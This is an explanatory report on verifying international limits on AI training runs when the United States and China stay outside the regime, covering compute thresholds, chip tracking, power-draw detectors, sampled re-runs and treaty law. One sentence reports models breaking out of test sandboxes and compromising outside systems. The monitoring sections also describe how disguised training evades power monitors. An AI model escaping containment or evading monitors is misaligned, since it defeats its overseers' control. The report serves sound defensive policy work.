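# International verification of AI training when the leading developer is outside the regime

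## What it means for an AI developer to be outside a verification body

International verification of AI training is a proposed arrangement in which states agree on rules for building the most capable AI models and let an international organisation check that all of them comply. Proposals for it borrow from older arrangements for nuclear material and chemical weapons and, like them, would let inspectors enter a country only if its government consents. This creates a difficulty because the leading developer, meaning the company or state project that trains the most capable models at a given time, may work in a country whose government has not consented. At the end of 2026 this is a practical problem, since the United States and China, the two countries at the front of AI development, have both stayed out of the main initiative for an international body.

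### Training runs and their size

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that produces those numbers or substantially improves them. The developer runs text, images or practice tasks through the model, measures the error in its output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of material. This usually takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

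Each adjustment takes a countable amount of arithmetic, so the size of a training run can be measured. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total for a run depends roughly on the number of chips, their working speed and the time they spend on the job. States can therefore write a compute threshold into an agreement, a total number of FLOP above which a developer must declare the run, admit inspectors or not start at all. Size is only a proxy for the abilities people worry about, since two runs of equal size can produce models of quite different ability. But a developer can state the planned size before the run begins, whereas nobody can be sure of a model's abilities until there is a model to test. Large runs also need expensive chips, a building to put them in and a great deal of electricity, all of which leave traces outside the company.

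### Verification and enforcement

A verification body is an international organisation that checks whether states keep an agreement and reports what it finds. The familiar example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare their nuclear material to the Agency. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, weigh and sample the material, check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits, and compare the results with the state's records. If the figures do not match and the state cannot explain why, the Agency's board can find it in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. Beyond that, the Agency can do little more than withhold its own technical help, since it has no troops and cannot order sanctions. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has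 compared the AI body he wants to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison fits the institution better than the material, because inspectors can weigh uranium but have to reconstruct the amount of past computation from records and machines.

Verification ends and enforcement begins when the International Atomic Energy Agency refers a case to the UN Security Council. Verification establishes whether a state kept a rule, and enforcement is what others do if it did not. A body can verify very well even when nobody enforces the rule, but much of the argument about AI proposals confuses the two. Critics who call a proposal toothless are usually talking about enforcement, so giving inspectors better instruments would not answer them. Likewise, threatening sanctions does not help an inspector who doesn't know where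 the chips are.

### Five ways of being outside

An outside developer is one that the verification body has no right to inspect, for whatever reason. In practice, the term also covers developers that the body has a right to inspect but cannot use that right. Depending on the case, the body may lack the legal right to ask questions or enter, physical access to the machines, information about what is running on them, or a means of putting pressure on the people in charge.

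A developer is most clearly outside a verification body when its home state, the one whose law governs it and whose consent inspection normally requires, never joined. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the body has no legal right to inspect the developer and therefore no physical access. It can still gather some information, because satellites can photograph a large data centre and companies publish a fair amount about their own models. But it has no declaration to check these observations against, and the non-member has promised nothing. Even if the body's analysts established beyond doubt that an enormous training run was under way, the run would not violate any commitment under the treaty. Members who wanted to act on the finding would need other grounds and another source of leverage, such as their own control over chips or customers.

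A state may also join the regime but exclude part of its work, typically whatever it classes as military or secret. For decades, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have opened only civilian sites of their choosing to the IAEA. With AI, the boundary between civilian and military work is much easier to cross. The same chips can train a commercial chatbot one month and a military planning system the next, and a company could move a project to the exempt side by signing a contract with its defence ministry. Inspectors would have legal authority, access and records only at the declared sites, and little idea of how much they were missing elsewhere. They could correctly report that every declared run had stayed below the threshold, and members would still not know what the leading developer was doing. Members would also find it awkward to put pressure on the state,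 since it would be using an exemption they had granted.

When a company from a member state trains its models in data centres in a non-member state, its home state still has legal authority over it and can demand records, impose fines or forbid training abroad. But inspectors cannot enter the data centres to compare the company's records with the machines, and a company that wanted to mislead them would know that they could not make this check.

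Geography can also help the body when a non-member's company builds in a member state. This could happen in the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and its partners announced a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The country has since endorsed the call for an international institution. A treaty could give inspectors access to such a site even if the company's headquarters stayed closed to them, but the host might not be willing to risk the investment by letting them in.

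A developer's home state can end inspections by withdrawing from the agreement or by remaining a member and refusing to admit inspectors. Withdrawal ends the right to inspect, usually after a notice period, while refusal violates the agreement but leaves the right intact. Either way, inspectors lose physical access, and the verification body is left with what it knew on the last day about which sites existed, how many chips they held and which runs were in progress. That information becomes outdated as operators move chips and copy models. How much this matters depends on breakout time, which is how long a state needs to complete what the agreement forbids once it stops complying. A government that already has a full data centre needs only the weeks or months of the training run itself, and less if it resumes a run that was in progress when inspections ended. Withdrawal or refusal does give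 the members a dated event to respond to, which they lack when a state has never joined.

The last way a developer can be outside the verification body is for its home state to belong to the regime while the company itself remains beyond the body's authority. Treaties mostly bind governments, but companies train most of the leading models. If the body has authority only over states, and the home state will not act against its own company, the body can do little more than ask the government to reconsider. It may still know a great deal about the company, because staff talk and companies publish. But it cannot put pressure on the company directly, and it lacks access because normally only national authorities can force a company to admit inspectors.

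A developer's home state can matter even when the company is willing to cooperate. The Trump administration had blocked US laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to their models for safety testing. It lifted the block on 11 October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The institute belongs to a US ally and no treaty was involved, but the decision still lay with Washington, however willing the companies may have been, and Washington could block access again.

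These situations can overlap or follow one another. Getting the missing state to sign the treaty, the usual diplomatic goal, solves only the problem of non-membership. A state that signed late and reluctantly would be likely to end up with a broad military exemption or to be lenient with its own companies.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

No international body had the right to inspect training runs in December 2026, so strictly speaking every developer was outside. The nearest thing to a founding document was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement that Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September 2026. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their day. The statement contains three requests. The first is for companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing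 before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. The second is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that every region has scientific expertise and trusted evaluation to draw on. The third is for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

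That last clause matters most for inspection, and it is cautiously worded. States are only to explore creating the institution. "Enable verification" could mean a corps of international inspectors, or something much lighter, such as shared methods for national institutes that do their own checking. The thresholds are also based on capability. An inspector can estimate the size of a run from chips, power and time, but finding out what a model can do requires testing it, so the developer has to hand it over or at least let testers use it. An institution that acts on capability would therefore depend more on an outside developer's goodwill than one that acts on compute.

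Pre-deployment testing that begins only when a model is about to be released would also come too late to prevent some incidents. CNA described recent cases in which models broke out of badly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems while developers were still testing them.

Press reports differ on how many countries signed. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on the day of the launch, gave 22 leaders from 20 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published a day later, gave 21 countries and the European Commission. The published list has 22 names, including Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and both Finland's president and its prime minister, which probably explains the extra country in the later count. The signatories included the heads of government of Germany,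 Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list of supporters. Russia was also missing, so the Call launched without the support of any of the five permanent members of the Security Council. The IAEA sends its hardest cases to the Council. If an AI body did the same, its hardest cases would go to a Council where five governments that had not called for its creation each hold a veto.

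The initiative gained support after its launch. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it on the first day and repeated its request for an institution. Nine more countries had signed by late October, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. That would bring the total to about thirty, still without the United States or China. Støre and Stubb held an online follow-up meeting on 28 October. Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), citing the Norwegian government, reported that leaders from 31 countries attended. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested there a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. He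 wanted the pilot to build confidence before states attempted a wider framework.

Wong's scheme is much more modest than an inspectorate, so it would be easier to start. A government can pass on a report about a failed test without letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. Even an outside developer could take part if its home state did not object. But participants choose what to report, so members would learn the least about those with the most to hide.

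*Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) reports that Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, told the public broadcaster NRK that the Call has no real power. He is right, since the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no technical threshold, as Hindustan Times also pointed out. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, made a more interesting criticism in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argued that politicians are losing control over companies rather than over a technology, and that a worldwide agreement will take years to negotiate while the companies carry on. He said the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing existing European law and existing laws against computer intrusion, holding developers liable, and threatening prison terms or fines in the billions.

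Spielkamp is surely right about the timing, but his remedy needs the support of the US government, the EU or both. The US has the most direct leverage over the leading American companies but has declined to use it in this way. The EU has leverage over companies that want to sell in Europe, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient for the risks from rogue AI systems. So the fifth way of being outside, in which a home state will not act against its own company, occurs here even though no treaty is in prospect.

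Supporters of an international body differ on what it should do. On 13 October around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter asking for a body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of significant incidents. They wanted frontier models to be cut off from external networks at first and to have independent oversight. Such a body would inspect a model's containment more than the size of its training run. CNA noted that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and that he regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures and not as signs of an existential risk. Someone who accepts his diagnosis could still want the engineering checked, but would have much weaker grounds for limiting how large a model anyone may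 train.

### The American and Chinese positions

The American refusal began before the Call. At the Paris summit of February 2025, around 60 countries signed a declaration in favour of transparent and sustainable AI and international regulation. MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025) reported that China signed it but the United States and Britain did not. In 2026 the United States declined international oversight again at the June summit of Pax Silica, its own grouping of states on AI and chip supply chains. It also turned down a French proposal in the G7, and President Trump repeated the refusal at the Asia-Pacific summit, APEC, on 19 November. According to Refresher's *Svetoví lídri varujú pred nekontrolovaným vývojom AI*, Trump says he rejects stricter rules because the United States must keep its lead over China.

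This argument is hard for the designers of a verification body to answer. They could offer better inspections to a government that feared cheating, but inspections do little for a government that values its lead for its own sake if the purpose of the agreement is to hold the leader back. Such a government might still accept a regime that bound China at least as tightly, so US consent depends in large part on China's.

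American companies do not always follow their government's position. On 9 November, six states (France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed a "Paris call for AI safety and security", in which the companies accepted some independent testing of their models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same objection about enforcement from the French safety group CeSIA. The company signatures change little for inspection, because OpenAI and Anthropic remain subject to US law. The US government has made no such commitment, and it showed earlier in the year that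 it was prepared to stop American laboratories from sharing models with a foreign tester.

China's stated position is more favourable to international institutions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, which is close to what Norway and Finland asked for three years later. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. He said it would promote cooperation and widen access to the technology, above all for developing countries. Support for such institutions does not imply consent to foreign inspection of Chinese data centres. China signed the broad declaration of 2025 but neither of the 2026 texts, one of which explicitly mentions verification.

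Washington and Beijing also have an AI dialogue, which includes a planned channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. The channel was not yet operational in mid-November 2026. It would bring together the two governments that every wider initiative has failed to attract, and a timely warning could be very valuable to both. But each government would decide when to notify the other, and neither would gain a right to see the other's training runs. Third countries would receive no notifications and gain no right of access.

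## Designing checks on training runs among members

A state that joins a verification body restrains its own developers on the understanding that other members will restrain theirs. If members cannot check this, the agreement may fail even before a leading developer outside it has any effect. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, members have to show that the computing work they declared was what they claimed, and that they did no other work on a comparable scale. The second is harder to prove, especially at sites unknown to inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found more measures for controlling known sites than for finding hidden ones.

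A 2024 list of verification methods by Akash Wasil and colleagues draws mainly on those arms inspectors already know, such as site visits, registries, satellites and whistleblowers. A year later, Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford added sensors attached to the machines, functions built into the chips and cryptographic proofs of training. In 2026, researchers began to build and test some of these, mostly on a single chip or a small model.

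### Choosing the rule

Members first have to decide what to restrict. A duty to declare lets developers train what they like but requires them to report any run above a certain size. The United States had such a rule for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Four of the eight proposals would require licensing, which means a developer needs approval before it starts a run. A cap forbids runs above a fixed size, and a ban forbids a whole activity, such as all training on chips that a member has set aside for running finished models.

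The choice of rule determines what inspectors have to find out. For a cap, they need to know only how much computation the developer used. For a licence, they also need to know whether the developer trained the model described in its application, which means examining code and data. A ban on training is the easiest to check, since any sign of training counts as a violation, but it burdens the developer the most.

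Requiring members to declare their training runs is politically a more modest first step than capping them, and diplomats tend to see it that way. But it saves inspectors little work, because confirming a declared figure takes nearly all the measurement that a cap would need. Missing a violation is more serious under a cap, since the hidden run may give the cheater the best model in the world, whereas a run hidden from a reporting rule deprives the other members of information.

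### Setting the threshold

Inspectors cannot see FLOP, so they have to convert a compute threshold into chips and days:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it rarely reaches that peak because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into useful work. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Gensyn, reports utilisation of 40.5 per cent with ordinary training software on one machine of eight H100s and 26.6 per cent across six machines on a slow network. At 40 per cent, a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips and draw nearly 30 megawatts.

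With 10,000 chips, the same run would take about 290 days. Two of the eight proposals limit processing speed as well as total processing. The speed limit sets a minimum time for any large run, so inspectors have at least that long to notice it.

Four of the proposals name a prohibited size for training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP, in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, to 10²⁷ FLOP. Reaching those sizes in our 100 days would take about 290 chips and 290,000 chips, respectively.

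These conversions assume today's algorithms, but algorithms improve. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a little less than a threefold improvement a year. Their uncertainty range was five to fourteen months. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year. The table starts from 29,000 chips and shows how many a developer would need later to build an equally capable model in the same 100 days.

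| Assumed improvement | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | about 3,200 chips | about 360 chips |
| Fourfold a year | about 1,800 chips | about 110 chips |
| Computation halves every five months | about 1,000 chips | about 40 chips |

A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP would allow much more capable models over time. After two years, a developer who stayed just below it could build a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, or nearly 3 × 10²⁷ at the fastest rate of progress. To keep a particular ability out of reach, members would have to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP within two years, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ at the fastest rate, and keep lowering it after that.

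These rates are averages over past language models, and nobody knows whether they will hold. An improvement discovered on a very large run may also help small runs less. But even the slowest rate in the table is too fast for a treaty that needs every parliament to ratify each amendment. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances offers a model, since its members can tighten existing limits by a vote that binds all of them. A threshold meant only to identify the largest current projects is easier to maintain, because it can stay where it is or rise with the industry.

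Lowering the threshold brings in more companies and smaller buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail well before the monitoring of known ones does. Members also need a rule for adding related runs together, since a developer could otherwise split a run to avoid the checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to bank customers splitting a payment to stay below the reporting limit.

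### Listing the chips

Once members have a threshold, the body needs to know where the relevant chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, because few companies make the chips while anyone can put up a large building. In the low-tech version, each member provides a list of its AI chips and their locations, and inspectors visit, count the chips, compare serial numbers with sales records and install cameras to detect any removals. Inspectors need to enter the data centre but don't need to see what the machines are running, and Scher and Thiergart judge that they could start immediately.

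New chips are easier to track than those already in use, since inspectors could register each one at the factory and follow it through packaging and shipping to a monitored site. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Many of the remaining chips' owners would probably be identified, but Koopmanschap and Barten think the owners of about a million chips might not be. A million chips would be enough for more than thirty runs of the size in our example. An honest list of the chips a member already has when it joins therefore matters more than almost anything inspectors do later, but it is also what they are least able to confirm.

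A chip can also help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the method as new but not invasive, and suggests that governments could use export controls to gain practice with it before any wider agreement. The method depends on the key staying secret, because another device with the key could reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart expect chips to need better protection against tampering before inspectors can rely on the result. Even a reliable result would not show what the chip is computing.

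### Accounting for chip time

Inspectors can check how chips are used by tracking computing time, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator declares how it used every chip, inspectors confirm as much of the record as they can, and the operator must then show that the unconfirmed time would not be enough for a forbidden run.

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, which gives it 10 million chip-days over 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so inspectors can rule one out by accounting for a little over 71 per cent of the total. If algorithms improve threefold a year and members lower the threshold to match, inspectors must account for about 97 per cent two years later, or 99 per cent at the fastest rate in the table. A falling threshold therefore makes inspectors' work harder even at sites that are fully open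 to them. The calculation also has to cover all of a member's sites together, because developers are getting better at spreading one run over several sites.

A site visit alone cannot verify a member's account of how it uses its chips. An inspector can count racks, check seals and see which cables leave the building, but cannot tell by looking whether a chip is training a model or answering customers' questions.

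### Measuring power

Training looks different from other work when inspectors measure electricity. The chips repeatedly compute, then pause to exchange results and adjust the parameters, so their power consumption rises and falls in a regular cycle. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current sensor around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples from seventeen language models and twenty-five other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, the running of finished models and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not encountered before. They then disguised the training in four ways and tested each disguise against a detector prepared for the other three. The detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the hardest in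 only 48 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model, though an extra rule raised this to 98 per cent or more. The disguises also slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent.

That approach requires examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work on the same type of chip and had the monitor raise an alarm at anything that did not resemble it. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the method depends on the quality of the original recording. If inspectors leave out a permitted activity, the monitor usually raises constant alarms and they notice the mistake. If the operator contaminates the recording, the monitor can miss real training. Inspectors therefore need to control the recording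 process, and they should regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip, but at that rate 29,000 chips would produce more than 3,000 false alarms an hour. An inspectorate would presumably ignore alarms from single chips and look for thousands at once, since a large run uses its chips at the same time. Neither experiment tested this approach.

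A single meter on the supply to the whole building would be cheaper and less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and searched its readings for the power pattern of training, which repeats about once a second. Their method found at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1 per cent of samples without a main training run. Only one of eight attempts at concealment defeated it, and with a full day of readings the method still caught at least 87 per cent of those runs. In small experiments, that concealment roughly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result, and at worst more than tripled it. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated data and nobody has yet reproduced them at a real data centre. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could also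 trigger the alarm.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation took place. The meter records only a total:

energy used = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overheads

The energy needed for one operation varies with the numbers being processed, the number format and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. An efficient operator can therefore do more work than it declares while its total energy use still looks normal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this range on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, an inspector could not use the readings to rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format. It fell to 5.9 per cent when the inspector could re-run the declared work and hold the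 operator to further restrictions.

That is a large improvement, but whether it is enough depends on the threshold. Our 29,000 chips could theoretically perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and 5.9 per cent of that is about 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the 5.9 per cent figure held for a whole site, this amount would be well below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but above the 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that might be enough for the same capability two years later.

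### Limiting and recording the network

Chips that train one large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer questions send out mostly text. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent forbidden runs instead of detecting them. Inspectors would allow, say, 128 chips to communicate quickly among themselves but give the group only a slow connection to everything else. The group could still serve customers, but it would be of little use in a large training run. The operator would have to let inspectors examine and guard the cables but would not have to show them its code, and existing equipment would probably need only minor changes. The method does not help when members want to permit a large run and check its content.

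Inspectors can also use a tap, a device on the cable that copies the traffic between chips, or between the data centre and the outside world, and later compare the copy with the declared work. Baker and colleagues consider taps promising because operators could add them to existing chips. They say the remaining work includes developing the devices and a reliable way to tell from the traffic whether a group of chips did only what its operator claimed.

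### Signed records and sampled re-runs

The most direct test of a declared run is to repeat some of its training steps, the small individual updates to the model's parameters. During the run, the developer saves the state of the model at intervals and computes a hash of every step, a short digital fingerprint that changes if even one number in the step changes. Each step's record includes the hash of the previous one, so replacing a step later changes every hash after it. When the run ends, the developer hands over the final hash, which fixes the whole history. Inspectors choose steps at random only after receiving it, then repeat them from the nearest saved state and compare the results.

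Inspectors can have a good chance of finding false records by checking only a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of detection when one record in a thousand is false, however many records there are. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP had a million steps, repeating 3,200 of them would take about 90 chips for 100 days, not counting any earlier steps that inspectors had to repeat to reach them. Small samples are much less effective. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) shows that ten checks on a run of 200 steps have only a 5 per cent chance of finding a single bad step.

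Xia and colleagues built a working check for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, and it rejected both false reports and skipped steps. They also tried to save time by concentrating on steps with unusual readings. This cut audit time by half to two-thirds in two cases but increased it by 38 per cent when the cheating left no unusual readings. Because the developer supplies the readings, a designer should probably still check a large random sample of steps.

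Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduced the burden on the developer. Their system makes a compact fingerprint of the parameters at every step, which lengthened training by at most 19% for models of up to 2 billion parameters. They designed it to settle scientific claims. In practice, it relies on a protected program that they assume the developer cannot forge or alter. This assumption is reasonable for a university laboratory but much less so for a government with an intelligence service.

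A more basic obstacle is that repeating a computation does not always give exactly the same result. Computers round numbers as they add, so adding in a different order gives a slightly different sum, and different chips add in different orders. Over a long run, these small differences grow. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order throughout the training of a model with 1.6 billion parameters, so anyone can now repeat any step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same result. This cost about five times as much as normal training. At their utilisation of around 5 per cent, our example would need some 230,000 chips instead of 29,000. Their run used 48 chips for 27.8 days, or about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of 10²⁶. They expect to reduce the cost, and will have to, because no developer is likely to accept a fivefold increase for the sake of inspection.

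Gensyn published its model and data, but a leading company would insist on a secure place for the re-run. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". Re-running can prove that a declared run took place as recorded, but no amount of engineering will let it detect a run that has no records, so inspectors still need the list of chips and the account of how the chips' time was used.

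### Hardware that attests to its own use

Chips could spare inspectors much of this work by keeping reliable records themselves. Each chip would check the software it loads, log what it runs and sign the log with a key stored inside the chip. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. Some of these functions are already common in AI chips, and customers use them for cybersecurity.

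But a state has more to fear from another state than a customer has from hackers. The government under inspection owns the chips, can take them apart and may have influence over the companies that make them. The inspecting governments also worry that a rival's supplier has built a hidden function into the chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that concluded no single technique gives enough assurance of a chip's integrity against a highly capable opponent.

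A compromise is to put a separate security processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues warn that, until researchers make substantial progress, operators could probably get around methods on or beside the chip, and that members might have to replace insecure chips.

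### Resolving doubts

Instruments will produce anomalies that somebody has to explain, and interviews are the cheapest way to start. Inspectors can talk separately to the engineers who planned a run, the technicians who maintain the machines and the staff who buy the electricity, and compare their accounts with the records. Whistleblower programmes let the same people come forward on their own. Baker and colleagues describe both methods as simple and well established, and consider whistleblower programmes ready for use. Nobody can say how well either method would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

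A secret run on thousands of chips would involve many people, any of whom might report it to inspectors. But a government that breaks a treaty can also threaten its employees' families. Witnesses therefore need a way to report without going through national authorities and, in the most serious cases, a safe country to move to. Members could promise both in the treaty and make retaliation against a witness a violation in itself.

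If doubts remain, a member can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site it finds suspicious. Six of the eight proposals include one. The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that members may be reluctant to use it. The convention has given its members this right since 1997, and none of them asked for such an inspection in the first 25 years. An accusation is a serious diplomatic step, and a wrong one makes the next harder. A sensible procedure would let the body's own staff first ask for records, interviews and a sampled re-run, without any member having to make an accusation.

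### Assurance and secrecy

Giving inspectors more access helps them verify compliance but also makes it easier for them to steal secrets. Negotiators faced this problem in the talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some unexplained tremors. By early 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven visits a year, while the Soviet Union had offered two or three. Nikita Khrushchev suspected that inspection was a cover for espionage, and John F. Kennedy needed the consent of a Senate that suspected Soviet cheating. The two sides did not agree on a number. In August they and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could monitor from outside the others' territory, but underground testing continued.

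An inspection quota has to bear some relation to the number of alarms, even if four visits a year seems a small difference to lose a comprehensive ban over. The simulated power meter of Kimpson and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent for a day's observation, which would produce about 37 false alarms a year at 100 sites. Members who allowed three or even seven visits a year would need other ways to explain most of them.

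Secrecy is also a bigger problem for AI than it was for nuclear testing. A visitor to a Soviet test area might have learned something about military bases, but could not have taken a weapon away. A finished model's parameters fit on a few storage drives, and anyone who copies them has the model. Even an inspector who copies nothing learns a good deal about how to repeat a training run by understanding it well enough to confirm it.

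Engineers have proposed several ways to give inspectors an answer without revealing the information behind it. Power meters and slow network connections do this crudely, without any access to code or parameters. Cankaya and colleagues propose a more ambitious design, in which a gateway on every cable into the data centre would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verification body. Inspectors could later pick a hash and demand the original traffic, which would go to a secure facility that reports only whether it complies with the rules. An optical splitter would let the developer see everything sent to the inspectors, so neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. The designers expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have not built one. The design would make it hard to get the results of hidden computation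 out of the data centre, but it would not stop the computation itself. Somebody would also have to guard the building against a second, secret connection.

A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that convinces a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies such proofs to finished models. The developer commits to a model before the auditor chooses the test questions, and then proves how that model performed without handing it over. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof took 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. This would suit a rule based on capability, like the one in the Norwegian and Finnish Call, but not a compute threshold, because the proof covers only the finished model and not the training that produced it.

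These methods could make a government more willing to admit inspectors, but nearly all of them still work only if it does. The table separates the checks that members can run only on each other from those they could also use on a state that has refused inspectors.

| Check | Does the inspected state have to consent? | State of readiness at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, seals and cameras | Yes | Possible with existing methods |
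| Tracking new chips from the factory | No, but the states that make and ship them do | Possible with existing methods; misses chips already sold |
| Location check by response delay | Yes, unless the seller makes it a condition of sale | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Power sensors on chips or at the site | Yes | Tested on single chips; simulated for whole sites |
| Network limits and taps | Yes | Limits need minor changes to equipment; taps need development |
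| Signed records and sampled re-runs | Yes, and the developer has to keep the records | Prototypes on small models |
| Zero-knowledge tests of a finished model | Yes, and the developer has to produce the proof | Prototype up to 13 billion parameters |
| Hardware that attests to its own use | Yes | Partly available; not secure enough against states |
| Interviews | Yes inside the country; no for people who have left | Possible now |
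| Whistleblower reports | No, though the state may punish its informants | Possible now; protection is difficult |
| Challenge inspection | Yes, in advance through the treaty, and again in practice at the gate | Possible now |
| Satellite images and other national technical means | No | In use; works best for large sites |

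## Establishing legal authority over an outside developer

If a leading developer's home state refuses inspection, the verification body needs another legal basis for asking questions, demanding records or entering a building. Under international law, member states have considerable freedom to regulate what a foreign company does abroad, but almost no freedom to enforce those rules in the company's home state.

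### Treaties and states that have not joined

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the standard rules for treaties. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that has not consented to it. China has joined the Convention. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. Neither government is likely to dispute Article 34, since it protects both from treaties that other countries write.

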